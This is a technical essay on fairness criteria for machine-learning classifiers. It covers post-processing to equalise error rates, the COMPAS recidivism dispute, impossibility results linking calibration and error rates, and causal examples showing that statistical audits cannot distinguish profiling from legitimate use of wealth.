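Suppose the lender with married and single applicants wants to move the single ones from false and true positive rates of 3% and 72% to the married group's 3% and 60%. Suppose also that a cut-off of 0.65 gives single applicants rates of 1% and 40%, and a cut-off of 0.4 gives them 5% and 80%. The lender can then reach the average, 3% and 60%, by approving every single applicant above 0.65 and flipping a fair coin for each one between 0.4 and 0.65. This approves 300 single repayers rather than the 360 a cut-off of 0.5 would have approved.

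The lender can satisfy equal opportunity without randomising when the ROC curves are continuous, because each group then has a cut-off that gives exactly the required true positive rate. If a score has only a few possible values, the curve has jumps and the lender may need to randomise. A yes-or-no prediction is the extreme case, with only two values, which is why the first example used a lottery even for equal opportunity.

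Finding the best point on a smooth curve is no longer a linear program, but Hardt and colleagues note that a simple search works, repeatedly comparing two candidate points and discarding the part of the range that can't contain the optimum. The same geometry can be used to meet several criteria at once. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) choose a point within each group's ROC hull so that approval rates, error rates and precision are all approximately equal across groups, then look for the mixture of cut-offs that changes the fewest predictions. On data about criminal defendants and incomes, they approximately met all three criteria while changing few predictions.

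All these methods require the lender to know each applicant's group when it decides, which *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) describes as a serious practical drawback. If the lender does not know the group, it can set the cut-off according to how likely the applicant is to belong to each group, given the other features. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) proves that the best fair classifier has this form when the protected attribute is unavailable as an input.

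Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, suggest a simpler method that runs the predictor twice, once with each value of the protected attribute, and averages the results. In tests with three datasets and three types of model, this reduced the average gap in error rates by up to 45% and changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. Averaging can't be expected to remove the gap, because it cancels only the predictor's use of the attribute itself, not its use of proxies for the attribute.

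### Why adjusting afterwards can be optimal

It might seem that a predictor trained without regard to fairness must be a poor starting point. Hardt and colleagues proved that a perfect score loses nothing. The Bayes-optimal score is the true probability of repayment given everything the lender knows about an applicant:

r*(x, a) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a).

For any loss function and any oblivious criterion, the lender can get the best predictor that satisfies the criterion from this score and the group alone.

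The proof starts with any fair predictor and replaces each applicant's decision with the one the predictor would give a random person from the same group with the same Bayes-optimal score. The new rule depends only on score and group. People with the same score and group are equally likely to repay, whatever their other features, because the score already contains all the information the features carry about repayment. The replacement therefore leaves the joint distribution of outcome, group and decision unchanged. Oblivious criteria and expected loss depend only on that distribution, so the new rule is as fair and as accurate as the original.

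No real lender has the Bayes-optimal score, so Hardt and colleagues also proved a bound for approximate ones. For equalised odds and equal opportunity,

loss of the adjusted predictor ≤ lowest possible loss of a fair predictor + 2√2 × d.

Here d measures how far the lender's score is from the ideal one. Among people in the same group with the same outcome, the share above a given cut-off may differ between the two scores, and d is the largest such difference over all cut-offs, groups and outcomes. If d is 0.01 and the loss is the share of wrong decisions, the adjusted predictor's error rate is at most 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best fair predictor.

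The proof is geometric. When d is small, each group's ROC curve is close to its ideal curve, so each group's actual region contains a point near the ideal solution. These points may differ between groups, but each region also contains the straight lines from its point to the bottom left and top right corners of the graph. A line from one region crosses a line from the other at a point that both groups can reach and that is still near the ideal solution. Because the loss is linear in the two error rates, it differs only slightly between this point and the ideal solution.

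Both results compare the adjusted predictor with other fair predictors. Hardt and colleagues point out that the adjusted predictor may still be inaccurate, or much less accurate than the unadjusted one.

### When it goes badly wrong

The theorems assume a good score. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows how poorly an adjusted predictor can perform without one.

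In one example, half of all applicants repay. Group membership A matches the outcome with probability 1 − ε, and a single feature X matches it with probability 1 − 2ε. If ε is 0.05, A matches 95% of the time and X 90%. The most accurate yes-or-no predictor ignores X and approves everyone with A = 1 and nobody with A = 0. This puts one group at (1, 1) on the ROC graph and the other at (0, 0), so adjusting the predictor can only move each group along the diagonal. Any adjustment that satisfies equalised odds is therefore no better than a coin flip. Yet approving only applicants with X = 1 would satisfy equalised odds and be right 90% of the time.

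This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem, because the theorem starts from probabilities, and the predictor lost information by reducing them to a yes or no. With ε = 0.05, the Bayes-optimal score for people with A = 1 is 99% if X = 1 and 68% if X = 0. For people with A = 0, it is 32% if X = 1 and 1% if X = 0. Cut-offs of 80% for A = 1 and 20% for A = 0 therefore approve exactly the people with X = 1.

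Keeping the score is not always enough. In their other example, Woodworth and colleagues restrict the lender to linear formulas that can use only a limited amount of information. The best such formula uses only A, so even the score contains no information about X, and the adjusted predictor is again useless.

They conclude that a lender should generally consider fairness during training as well. Their procedure uses half of the data to train the most accurate predictor whose error rates are roughly equal across groups, and the other half to adjust it. Training alone isn't enough, because a flexible model can have equal error rates on its training data and unequal ones elsewhere. The adjustment estimates only a few probabilities, so the amount of data needed to guarantee fairness doesn't grow with the model's complexity.

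The difficult step is training. Woodworth and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, even a version for linear predictors can take exponential time. They therefore also proposed a weaker criterion that constrains only the correlations between score, group and outcome. For linear predictors with squared error, adjusting the best unconstrained predictor after training meets this criterion with no extra loss.

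### Comparisons with training-time methods

How often such failures occur in practice is an empirical question. By 2023, hundreds of papers had claimed to improve on post-processing, either by changing the training data or by adding a fairness constraint to training. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argued that most of the comparisons with post-processing were unfair in two ways.

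One problem was that researchers usually required post-processing to equalise error rates exactly, but let other methods leave a gap and keep the higher accuracy it allowed. Cruz and Hardt therefore wrote a linear program that lets the groups' rates differ by up to a chosen amount r. In the first example above, r = 0.1 would leave group 1 unchanged and lower group 0's true positive rate only to 70%, giving accuracies of 71.9% and 70%.

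The other problem was that the methods started from different underlying models, so a better result might only mean a better model. The researchers addressed this with "unprocessing", which takes a model trained to be fair and chooses new cut-offs for each group to maximise accuracy, without regard to fairness. This shows how good the underlying scores are, and they can then post-process those scores like any others.

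They used five prediction tasks from US census data, such as income and employment, with between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. For each task they trained 1,000 models, covering 20 combinations of model type and fairness method with 50 random settings of each. Further tests on two racial groups instead of four, and on a survey of medical spending, brought the total to 11,000 models. In each case they picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and post-processed it to every level of r. The resulting model matched or beat all the others at every level, within 95% confidence intervals. Post-processing also took little computing time, whereas one of the best training-time methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

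Hardt helped to invent the method that performed best, but the study is carefully designed and its code is public. Training-time methods can still be useful, since a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores on three of the five census tasks. The study covers only tabular data, where Cruz and Hardt think standard models already come close to the Bayes-optimal score. That would explain why the failures described by Woodworth and colleagues did not appear, but the same may not hold for images or text.

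Ferrara still describes training-time methods as typically giving the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because they optimise both together. But training-time methods and post-processing may differ less than this suggests. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) applies training-time techniques to the outputs of a finished model and matches the original versions almost exactly. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), combining the two approaches did not help much, as models that received both generally performed between models that received only one.

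*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026), the largest recent benchmark, tests a harder setting, in which models are trained on artificial records generated with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. It covered four datasets, three types of model, twelve levels of privacy and 20 random repetitions. It scored each method by combining accuracy (or a similar measure) with the gap in either true positive rates or approval rates. Post-processing did better than changing the training data in 72.8% of comparisons and better than constrained training in 79.2%.

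The average margins were small, at 0.02 and 0.03 on a scale where 0 is ideal. Angelozzi and Arcolezi also counted only the better of two post-processing methods and left out a third, less reliable one, so the approach looks somewhat better than it would to someone who had to choose a method in advance. They did not measure full equalised odds. Still, they plausibly attribute the result to post-processing working directly on predictions, while the other methods have to learn their corrections from noisy data.

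### When the rates are estimates

In practice, the lender estimates its error rates from a sample, and equal rates in the sample don't guarantee equal rates among future applicants. Woodworth and colleagues calculated how many records it takes to reliably detect a given gap in error rates between groups. The number quadruples if the gap is half as large and doubles if the rarest combination of group and outcome is half as common.

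In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied the post-processing tool in Fairlearn, a widely used software package, to 21 combinations of model and dataset, including loans, bar exams and criminal records. Using the tool to enforce equalised odds reduced the gap in error rates in 15 cases and increased it in six. The gap fell from 52.8 percentage points to 0.7 for one model of bar exam results, but rose from 7.3 points to 17.7 for one model of farm loans.

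Some of the failures come from tiny groups. The test data on criminal defendants included seven Asian people and one Native American, and one model's gap fell from 100 points to 29.6 when Narla left out groups this small. Other failures come from choosing the cut-offs on the same records that trained the model. A random forest, a type of model that can almost memorise its training data, is far more accurate on those records than on new ones, so the cut-offs are based on error rates that don't hold for new records. When Narla used the tool to equalise approval rates for a random forest that predicted students' results, the gap grew from 23.5 points to 36.3. When he chose the cut-offs on records that the model was not trained on, the gap fell to 0.7.

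## Why equal error rates conflict with calibration

Suppose the lender chooses its cut-offs on fresh records and meets equalised odds exactly. In the example with married and single applicants, it then approves 90% of repayers and 15% of defaulters in both groups. Among those approved, 96% of married applicants repay but only 86% of single applicants do (450 of 525), because a larger share of single applicants are defaulters. Before the adjustment, 96% of approved applicants repaid in both groups, but the error rates differed. In 2016, a dispute over a program that American courts use led several researchers to prove that this kind of conflict is almost unavoidable.

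### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Courts in many parts of the United States consult it when setting bail, sentencing or granting parole. Its inputs don't include race. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

The news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and searched public records for new arrests within two years of each score. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, with medium and high risk combined.

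| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Here Y = 1 means that the person reoffends, so a positive prediction is unfavourable, unlike in lending. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk. Since the favourable outcome is Y = 0, equal opportunity means equal false positive rates.

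ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high rating. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have a low rating. The vendor, Northpointe (since renamed Equivant), objected in *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics ignored the groups' different base rates. It pointed instead to precision, which was similar for both groups. Other critics of ProPublica checked calibration and found that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended about equally often.

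The base rates in the table are probably too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the data set had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects precision but hardly changes the error rates, because each error rate is calculated only among people with the same outcome. "Reoffending" here means a recorded arrest, which is not the same as committing a crime.

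### The identity behind the dispute

Both sides had read the table correctly, and a little algebra shows why. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision, also called positive predictive value or PPV, gives two expressions for the ratio of false to true positives:

FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and therefore

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain the COMPAS figures. The false positive rate is 1.06 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.449 for black defendants and 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235 for white defendants. The middle factor, which depends on precision, is a little higher for white defendants, so the gap comes from the other two. Of these, the first, which depends only on the base rate, differs more between the groups.

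If COMPAS had a precision of 61% and a true positive rate of 63% in both groups, its false positive rates would be 43% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Other values for the shared precision and true positive rate would change both numbers, but the rate for black defendants would still be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

A designer who wants equal false positive rates must therefore accept unequal false negative rates or unequal precision. One option is to hold precision at 59% in both groups and lower the false positive rate for black defendants to 23.5%. The identity then requires their false negative rate to rise from 28% to about 68%, so the tool would miss most of the black defendants who go on to reoffend. The other option is to give black defendants the same two error rates as white defendants and let precision differ. A medium or high rating would then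 mean a 70% chance of reoffending for a black defendant and 59% for a white one. Chouldechova thinks the second option may be preferable, at least in some cases, and notes that even a small difference in precision allows a wide range of error rates.

### The general result

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are meant as probabilities. They consider three conditions:

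- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with score v, a fraction v turn out positive.
- Balance for the negative class: people who turn out negative have the same average score in every group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who turn out positive have the same average score in every group.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

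The proof needs only averages. Let x be the average score of people who turn out negative and y the average score of those who turn out positive. If the score is balanced, x and y are the same in both groups. If it is calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate p, so

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x.

If y is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. If y is 1, then x must be 0, and the score is perfect. Suppose, for example, that non-reoffenders in Broward County had an average score of 0.3 in both groups. Calibrated scores would then have to average 0.72 among black reoffenders and 0.54 among white ones.

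Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

For yes-or-no predictions, the exceptions are a little wider. Groups with different base rates can have equal precision and equal error rates if the tool makes no false positives at all, even if it misses some reoffenders. (A tool that never identifies a single reoffender is another exception, but a useless one.)

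Both results still allow a court to keep a calibrated score and equalise the error rates of its decisions by using separate cut-offs and lotteries, as Hardt and colleagues propose. But the court would then sometimes detain one defendant and release another with the same estimated risk because they belong to different groups. Whether that is fair depends on which criterion matters more, which the theorems don't establish.

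### How risk is spread within a group

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, think the choice between equal error rates and calibration is false because error rates are a poor measure of fairness. They reason that if a judge has accurate risk estimates, and preventing a violent crime is worth detaining four people, the judge should detain everyone whose risk is above 25%. Applying that cut-off to everybody holds all defendants to the same standard. Each group's error rates then depend on how many of its members are far above the cut-off, just above it or below it.

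Even when risk scores are accurate and everyone faces the same cut-off, false positive rates can differ widely between groups. Suppose a judge detains anyone whose risk of reoffending is above 50%. In one group of 100 people, everyone has a 45% risk, so the judge detains nobody and the false positive rate is zero. In another group of 100, half have a 60% risk and half have a 10% risk. The judge detains the first half, including 20 of the 65 people in the group who would not have reoffended. The false positive rate is therefore 31%, although this group has the lower base rate (35%, compared with 45%).

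Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Discrimination appears at the margin, which is the level of risk at which the judge starts detaining people, but error rates also depend on people whose risk is far from that level.

Corbett-Davies and Goel apply this to Broward County, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. If 25% is the right risk cut-off for detention, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates is to raise it to 31% for black defendants and lower it to 17% for white defendants. (Their text prints these figures the other way round, but only this order fits their argument.) White defendants with a 20% risk would then be jailed unnecessarily, while black defendants with a 28% risk would be released. Since most victims of violent crime know the offender, the harm from those releases would fall mainly on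 black communities.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also challenge the claim by Hardt and colleagues that equal error rates encourage better data collection. In the Broward data, the area under the ROC curve is 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the higher false positive rate for black defendants does not come from worse information. When they blurred the scores of black defendants, by merging high-risk and low-risk people and giving them all the average score, that group's false positive rate fell. It matched the white rate once the area under the curve was down to 0.57, barely better than guessing. This counts against equalising false positive rates alone, which is what equal opportunity requires here. It counts less against equalised odds, because blurring the scores also makes the tool miss more reoffenders.

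The false positive rate can also improve when a group's treatment gets worse. Suppose the police in Broward County arrested another 1,000 black people for minor drug offences, and all of them got low ratings and did not reoffend. There would still be 805 false positives, but the number of non-reoffenders would rise from 1,795 to 2,795, so the false positive rate would fall from 44.9% to 28.8%.

Calibration alone does not prevent discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid black customers and scores applicants only by postcode. If black and white residents of the same area default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still refuse reliable black borrowers who live in areas with high default rates by ignoring their incomes and credit records. This resembles redlining, an illegal practice with a long history in American banking.

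### Does a gap in error rates wrong anyone?

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher marking papers from two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, while section 2 has 10 and 20. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in section 2, four of them wrongly, so 80% of the Bs are correct in both sections. But 10% of the papers that deserve an A in section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in section 2.

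Filbert wrote an A paper in section 2, got a B, and complains that he would have been better off in section 1. Long answers that a B had the same 20% chance of being wrong in either section, so changing sections would not have helped him. Filbert can complain about the mistake, but he can't complain that his section was treated unfairly if he has no reason to prefer the other one.

Whether Filbert's complaint is justified depends on how the mistakes came about. If the teacher misjudged one A paper in ten in each section, the error rates would be equal and precision would differ. To get Long's figures, either the A papers in section 2 must be harder to tell from B papers, or the teacher must mark them more harshly. Long stipulates that the teacher marks both sections the same way, and if so, he is right about Filbert. But harsher marking could produce exactly the same counts, and Filbert's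 complaint would then be justified even though precision is equal.

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, avoids the problem by using an example in which the procedure is obviously fair. Each person gets a coin correctly labelled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the labelled rates, half the people in each room get heads.

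| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The predictor ignores the rooms and nobody could improve on it. Yet even with equal base rates, it satisfies only one of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, calibration within groups. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness, though failing one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

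This is a convincing argument against treating equal error rates as a universal requirement. It is less convincing for courts, since rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect which coin a person gets, as Hedden acknowledges. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. One difference is that the label on a coin gives the chance for that coin, whereas a risk tool estimates a defendant's chances from the records of other people.

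### Who bears the mistakes

The best argument for comparing error rates is that they record which people suffer from a tool's mistakes. Chouldechova makes this precise. Suppose a medium or high rating adds a fixed amount to a defendant's sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is then

extra penalty × (FPR of black defendants − FPR of white defendants).

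If the extra penalty is 12 months, black non-reoffenders in Broward County serve 2.6 months more on average than white ones. Calibration doesn't reduce this difference, and differences in age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge explain only part of it. Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high rating were 2.6 times as high for black non-reoffenders as for white ones before adjusting for these factors, and 1.7 times as high afterwards.

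Loi, Herlitz and Heidari offer a principle that explains why this might be unfair. Under this principle, people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or other morally arbitrary traits. If only a future crime can justify detaining someone, everyone who would not commit one is equal in this respect, and their chances of detention should not depend on race.

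Long thinks this confuses two situations. If officials knew which 150 people deserved a place on a trip but had only 120 places, a fair lottery would give all 150 the same chance. But a judge doesn't know who will reoffend and has to act on an estimate of risk. The disagreement is therefore about what justifies detention. A single cut-off on an accurate score treats equals equally if the justification is the defendant's risk, given what the judge can know, whereas equal error rates come closer to doing so if it is what the defendant would actually do.

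Long also objects that equalising false positive rates could hurt the group it is supposed to help. If officials used COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of reoffending, equal false positive rates would mean giving it to fewer black people. But a false positive would then be a windfall, and the mistakes would harm those who need the money and miss out. Under the principle of Loi and colleagues, the comparison would presumably be between false negative rates instead. So the objection shows that which error rate to compare depends on the decision, not that error rates never matter.

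The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a 2025 argument by Hu that questions whether calibration deserves its special status. Unless a score is perfect, it can't be calibrated for every group to which people belong, which challenges the defenders' claim that calibration makes a score mean the same thing for everybody. Corbett-Davies and Goel found, for example, that among people with a COMPAS score of seven, more than 60% of men reoffended, compared with less than 50% of women. A tool can therefore be roughly calibrated by race and badly calibrated by sex, so someone has to decide which groups matter, as they do when comparing error rates.

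Others measure how a tool balances false positives against false negatives. According to the Encyclopedia, Babic and Johnson King argued in 2025 that fairness means caring equally about each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that such a difference gives reason to suspect unfairness but does not amount to it. This caution is justified because the ratio also depends on base rates.

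Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, criticises most definitions of fairness for reflecting the interests of decision-makers, such as profit. He would rather study how automated decisions affect people's welfare across and within groups. Chouldechova's formula suggests a practical use for this approach. If a medium or high rating added three months to a sentence instead of 12, the average difference in sentences between black and white non-reoffenders would fall from 2.6 months to about 0.6, without any change to the scores.

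## Two different causal stories that produce the same data

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which statistics matter, but both judged COMPAS from the same facts about each defendant: race, score and whether police arrested the person again. Hardt and colleagues proved that records of this kind can be identical for two predictors that most people would judge differently. Their proof compares two imaginary situations, Scenario I and Scenario II.

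### Profiling and wealth

In Scenario I, a lender has a record of each applicant's financial activity, X₂, which is related to group membership A only through repayment Y. The lender also knows A, or a feature X₁ that reveals it, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. The graph is X₁ ← A → Y → X₂. A score based on the financial record alone would satisfy equalised odds, because the only path from A to X₂ runs through Y. But one group repays more often than the other, so the lender predicts repayment better if it also raises or lowers scores by group. Hardt and colleagues describe this as a kind of profiling.

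In Scenario II, the lender knows each applicant's wealth, X₃. Wealth differs between the groups and directly affects repayment, Y. Group membership, A, affects repayment only through wealth, so the graph is A → X₃ → Y. The best score is wealth alone. Using wealth does not seem directly discriminatory, but the score fails equalised odds. Y does not lie between A and X₃, so looking only at people with the same outcome does not block the path between them.

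The best score therefore fails equalised odds in both scenarios, although it profiles people by group in only one of them. No test of the same type can distinguish the two scenarios.

### Building the two scenarios

To keep the formulas short, A and Y take the values 1 and −1 here, so Y = −1 means default. Half of the applicants have A = 1. In Scenario I,

Pr(Y = y | A = a) = 1/(1 + exp(−2ay)) and X₂ = Y + noise,

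where the noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The first formula gives repayment rates of 88.1% for people with A = 1 (the high-repayment group) and 11.9% for people with A = −1 (the low-repayment group).

The best score follows from Bayes' rule. Before the lender looks at the financial record, the odds that someone in group a repays, Pr(Y = 1)/Pr(Y = −1), are exp(2a). Records of repayers follow a bell curve centred at 1, and records of defaulters follow one centred at −1. Seeing a record of x therefore multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two curves' heights at x:

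exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / exp(−(x + 1)²/2) = exp(2x).

The new odds are exp(2a) × exp(2x) = exp(2(a + x)). They depend only on the sum a + x, so the lender loses nothing by using R* = A + X₂ as its score, and

Pr(Y = 1 | R* = r) = 1/(1 + exp(−2r)).

(The published proof has an extra factor of 2 in the exponent at this step, which does not affect the result.)

Scenario II starts with wealth. A person in group a draws X₃ from a bell curve centred at a + 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2a)), and otherwise from one centred at a − 1. In the high-repayment group, 88.1% of people therefore have wealth scattered around 2 and the rest around 0. In the low-repayment group, 11.9% have wealth scattered around 0 and the rest around −2. Wealth alone then determines the chance of repayment:

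Pr(Y = 1 | X₃ = x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)).

The score is R* = X₃.

### Why the records match

The group sizes, the distribution of scores within each group, and the chance of repayment for each score and group together determine the joint distribution of A, R* and Y. If all three are the same in both causal stories, the joint distribution is the same too.

| | Scenario I | Scenario II |
|---|---|---|
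| Share with A = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| R* in group a | a + Y + noise, so centred at a + 1 for repayers and a − 1 for defaulters | The same mixture, by construction |
| Chance of repayment at R* = r in group a | 1/(1 + exp(−2r)), from Bayes' rule | 1/(1 + exp(−2r)), by construction |

In both scenarios the equalised-odds score is R̃ = R* − A. This is the financial record X₂ in Scenario I, and X₃ − A in Scenario II, which is wealth with a deduction or bonus for group membership. Because R̃ is the same function of R* and A in both scenarios, the joint distribution of all four variables is also the same. Every oblivious test depends only on this distribution, so it gives the same result for both lenders.

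No other equalised-odds score does better than R̃. Within one group A is constant, so the financial record X₂ is the lender's only evidence, and a cut-off on it gives the highest possible true positive rate for any false positive rate. Among people with the same outcome, X₂ has the same distribution in both groups. The groups therefore share one ROC curve and reach each point on it at the same cut-off, so a single cut-off on X₂ is the best a lender can do under equalised odds. The same argument applies in Scenario II, because X₃ and A together give the same information as R* and A.

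The match does not depend on the convenient numbers that Hardt and colleagues chose. If a score is calibrated across groups, so that A and Y are independent given the score, we can imagine a world in which each person's wealth equals that score and people at each level of wealth repay as often as people with that score actually do. This world produces the same records. Any calibrated score therefore fits some version of Scenario II, however the lender arrived at it.

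### What the correction does

Suppose the lender treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad and approves everyone whose score is above 0. For R*, the scores of repayers in the high-repayment group follow a bell curve centred at 2, so 97.7% of them are approved. The other rates are calculated in the same way.

| | R*, high-repayment group | R*, low-repayment group | R̃, high-repayment group | R̃, low-repayment group |
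|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.500 | 0.023 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| True positive rate | 0.977 | 0.500 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 92.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Precision | 93.5% | 74.8% | 97.5% | 41.8% |
| Share approved | 92.0% | 8.0% | 76.0% | 24.0% |

The correction equalises the error rates but raises the number of mistakes from about 80 to about 159 per 1,000 applicants. The adjusted score is also no longer calibrated, since an applicant with a score of 0 has an 88.1% chance of repaying in one group and an 11.9% chance in the other. R* is calibrated, but its yes-or-no decisions have unequal precision because the approved members of the high-repayment group mostly score well above the cut-off.

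These figures hold in both scenarios, but their implications for individual applicants differ. In Scenario I, two people might both have a financial record of 0.5. Under R*, the one in the high-repayment group scores 1.5 and gets the loan, while the one in the low-repayment group scores −0.5 and does not. The decisions differ only because of group membership. Under R̃, both score 0.5 and get the loan, so the correction has removed the profiling.

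In Scenario II, two people who each have wealth of 0.5 have a 73% chance of repaying, and the lender approves both under R*. Under R̃, the score of the person in the high-repayment group drops to −0.5 and the lender refuses the loan, while the score of the person in the low-repayment group rises to 1.5 and the lender approves it. The correction makes the lender treat them differently because of their group, which it did not do under R*.

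Hardt and colleagues call this shift "corrective discrimination" and compare it to affirmative action. They argue that it is justified because an uncertain score depends more on group membership than the outcome does. That is true in this example, where R* approves 92% of one group and 8% of the other, although 88% and 12% would repay. But the correction reduces the gap in approval rates from 84 percentage points to 52, well below the 76-point gap in repayment. People who think the groups' difference in wealth is itself unjust may welcome that, while others will see applicants losing loans because of their group.

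The lender can make this correction without a lottery by using R* with a cut-off of 1 for the high-repayment group and −1 for the low-repayment group. This works because the two groups' ROC curves for R* trace the same line, although the high-repayment group reaches each point at a cut-off 2 higher. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching", and call them "identical" only if they also agree at every cut-off. The area under each curve is 0.92, so an auditor who compared only the areas would find no difference between the groups, even if the lender were profiling.

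### Access to the features

Oblivious tests ignore the features, so an auditor might ask for those too. Suppose the lender provides X₁, X₂ and X₃ for every applicant. In both scenarios, X₁ equals A and X₃ is the sum of X₁ and X₂. In Scenario I, someone calculated X₃ by adding group membership to a financial record. In Scenario II, someone calculated X₂ by subtracting group membership from wealth. The auditor can't tell which happened without knowing what the columns measure.

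In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla, Hardt and colleagues (2017) turned this observation into a theorem about observational criteria in general. It concerns "unresolved discrimination", which roughly means that A influences a prediction by a route that nobody has accepted as legitimate. According to Theorem 1, no observational criterion can determine in general whether the best unconstrained score, or the best score that satisfies equalised odds, exhibits unresolved discrimination. This holds even if an auditor knows the joint distribution of A, Y and all the features, and people have already agreed which variables are legitimate.

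The proof uses the two scenarios again. Suppose everyone accepts X₃ as a legitimate basis for lending. In Scenario II, A affects the best score only through X₃, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In Scenario I there is, because the lender puts A into the score directly. The results can be reversed for the equalised-odds score. If people accept actual repayment as a legitimate route, that score is unobjectionable in Scenario I, where A affects the financial record only through repayment, but objectionable in Scenario II, where the lender subtracts A from wealth.

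"Generally" in the theorem means that no observational criterion gives the right answer in every case, and one pair of cases is enough to prove that. Some data may still rule out some causal stories.

### A cancellation that optimisation creates

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply exactly the same independences. The two graphs that fitted the marriage and income data are equivalent, but Kilbertus and colleagues point out that the graphs for Scenarios I and II are not, and that they can produce the same data only if faithfulness fails.

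Both scenarios violate faithfulness, which requires two variables joined by an arrow to remain related whatever else we condition on, because conditioning cannot block a direct arrow. In Scenario I, an arrow runs from A to Y, but A and Y are independent among people with the same R*. In Scenario II, the lender uses A to build R̃, so an arrow runs from A to R̃, but the two are independent among people with the same outcome.

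Effects rarely cancel exactly by chance, but people choose how a predictor weighs its inputs, and the weights they choose can make effects cancel. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that failures of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors, as the numerical example illustrates.

In Scenario I, an applicant from the high-repayment group with a financial record of −0.5 and an applicant from the low-repayment group with a record of 1.5 both have R* = 0.5. Their odds of repayment are exp(2) × exp(−1) and exp(−2) × exp(3) respectively, where the first factor in each product comes from group membership and the second from the record. Both products equal exp(1), which is a 73% chance of repayment. Minimising error is enough to produce this cancellation, because a score that uses all the available information about repayment leaves nothing for group membership to add.

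The two scenarios produce exactly the same data only if the score is exactly optimal. Suppose the lender gave group membership slightly too little weight and used R = 0.9A + X₂. An applicant with a score of 0 would have a 55% chance of repaying in the high-repayment group and a 45% chance in the low-repayment group. With enough records, an auditor could detect this difference and rule out the version of Scenario II in which the score is wealth and nothing else affects repayment. This still would not prove profiling, because a lender that measured wealth inaccurately could produce the same kind of difference.

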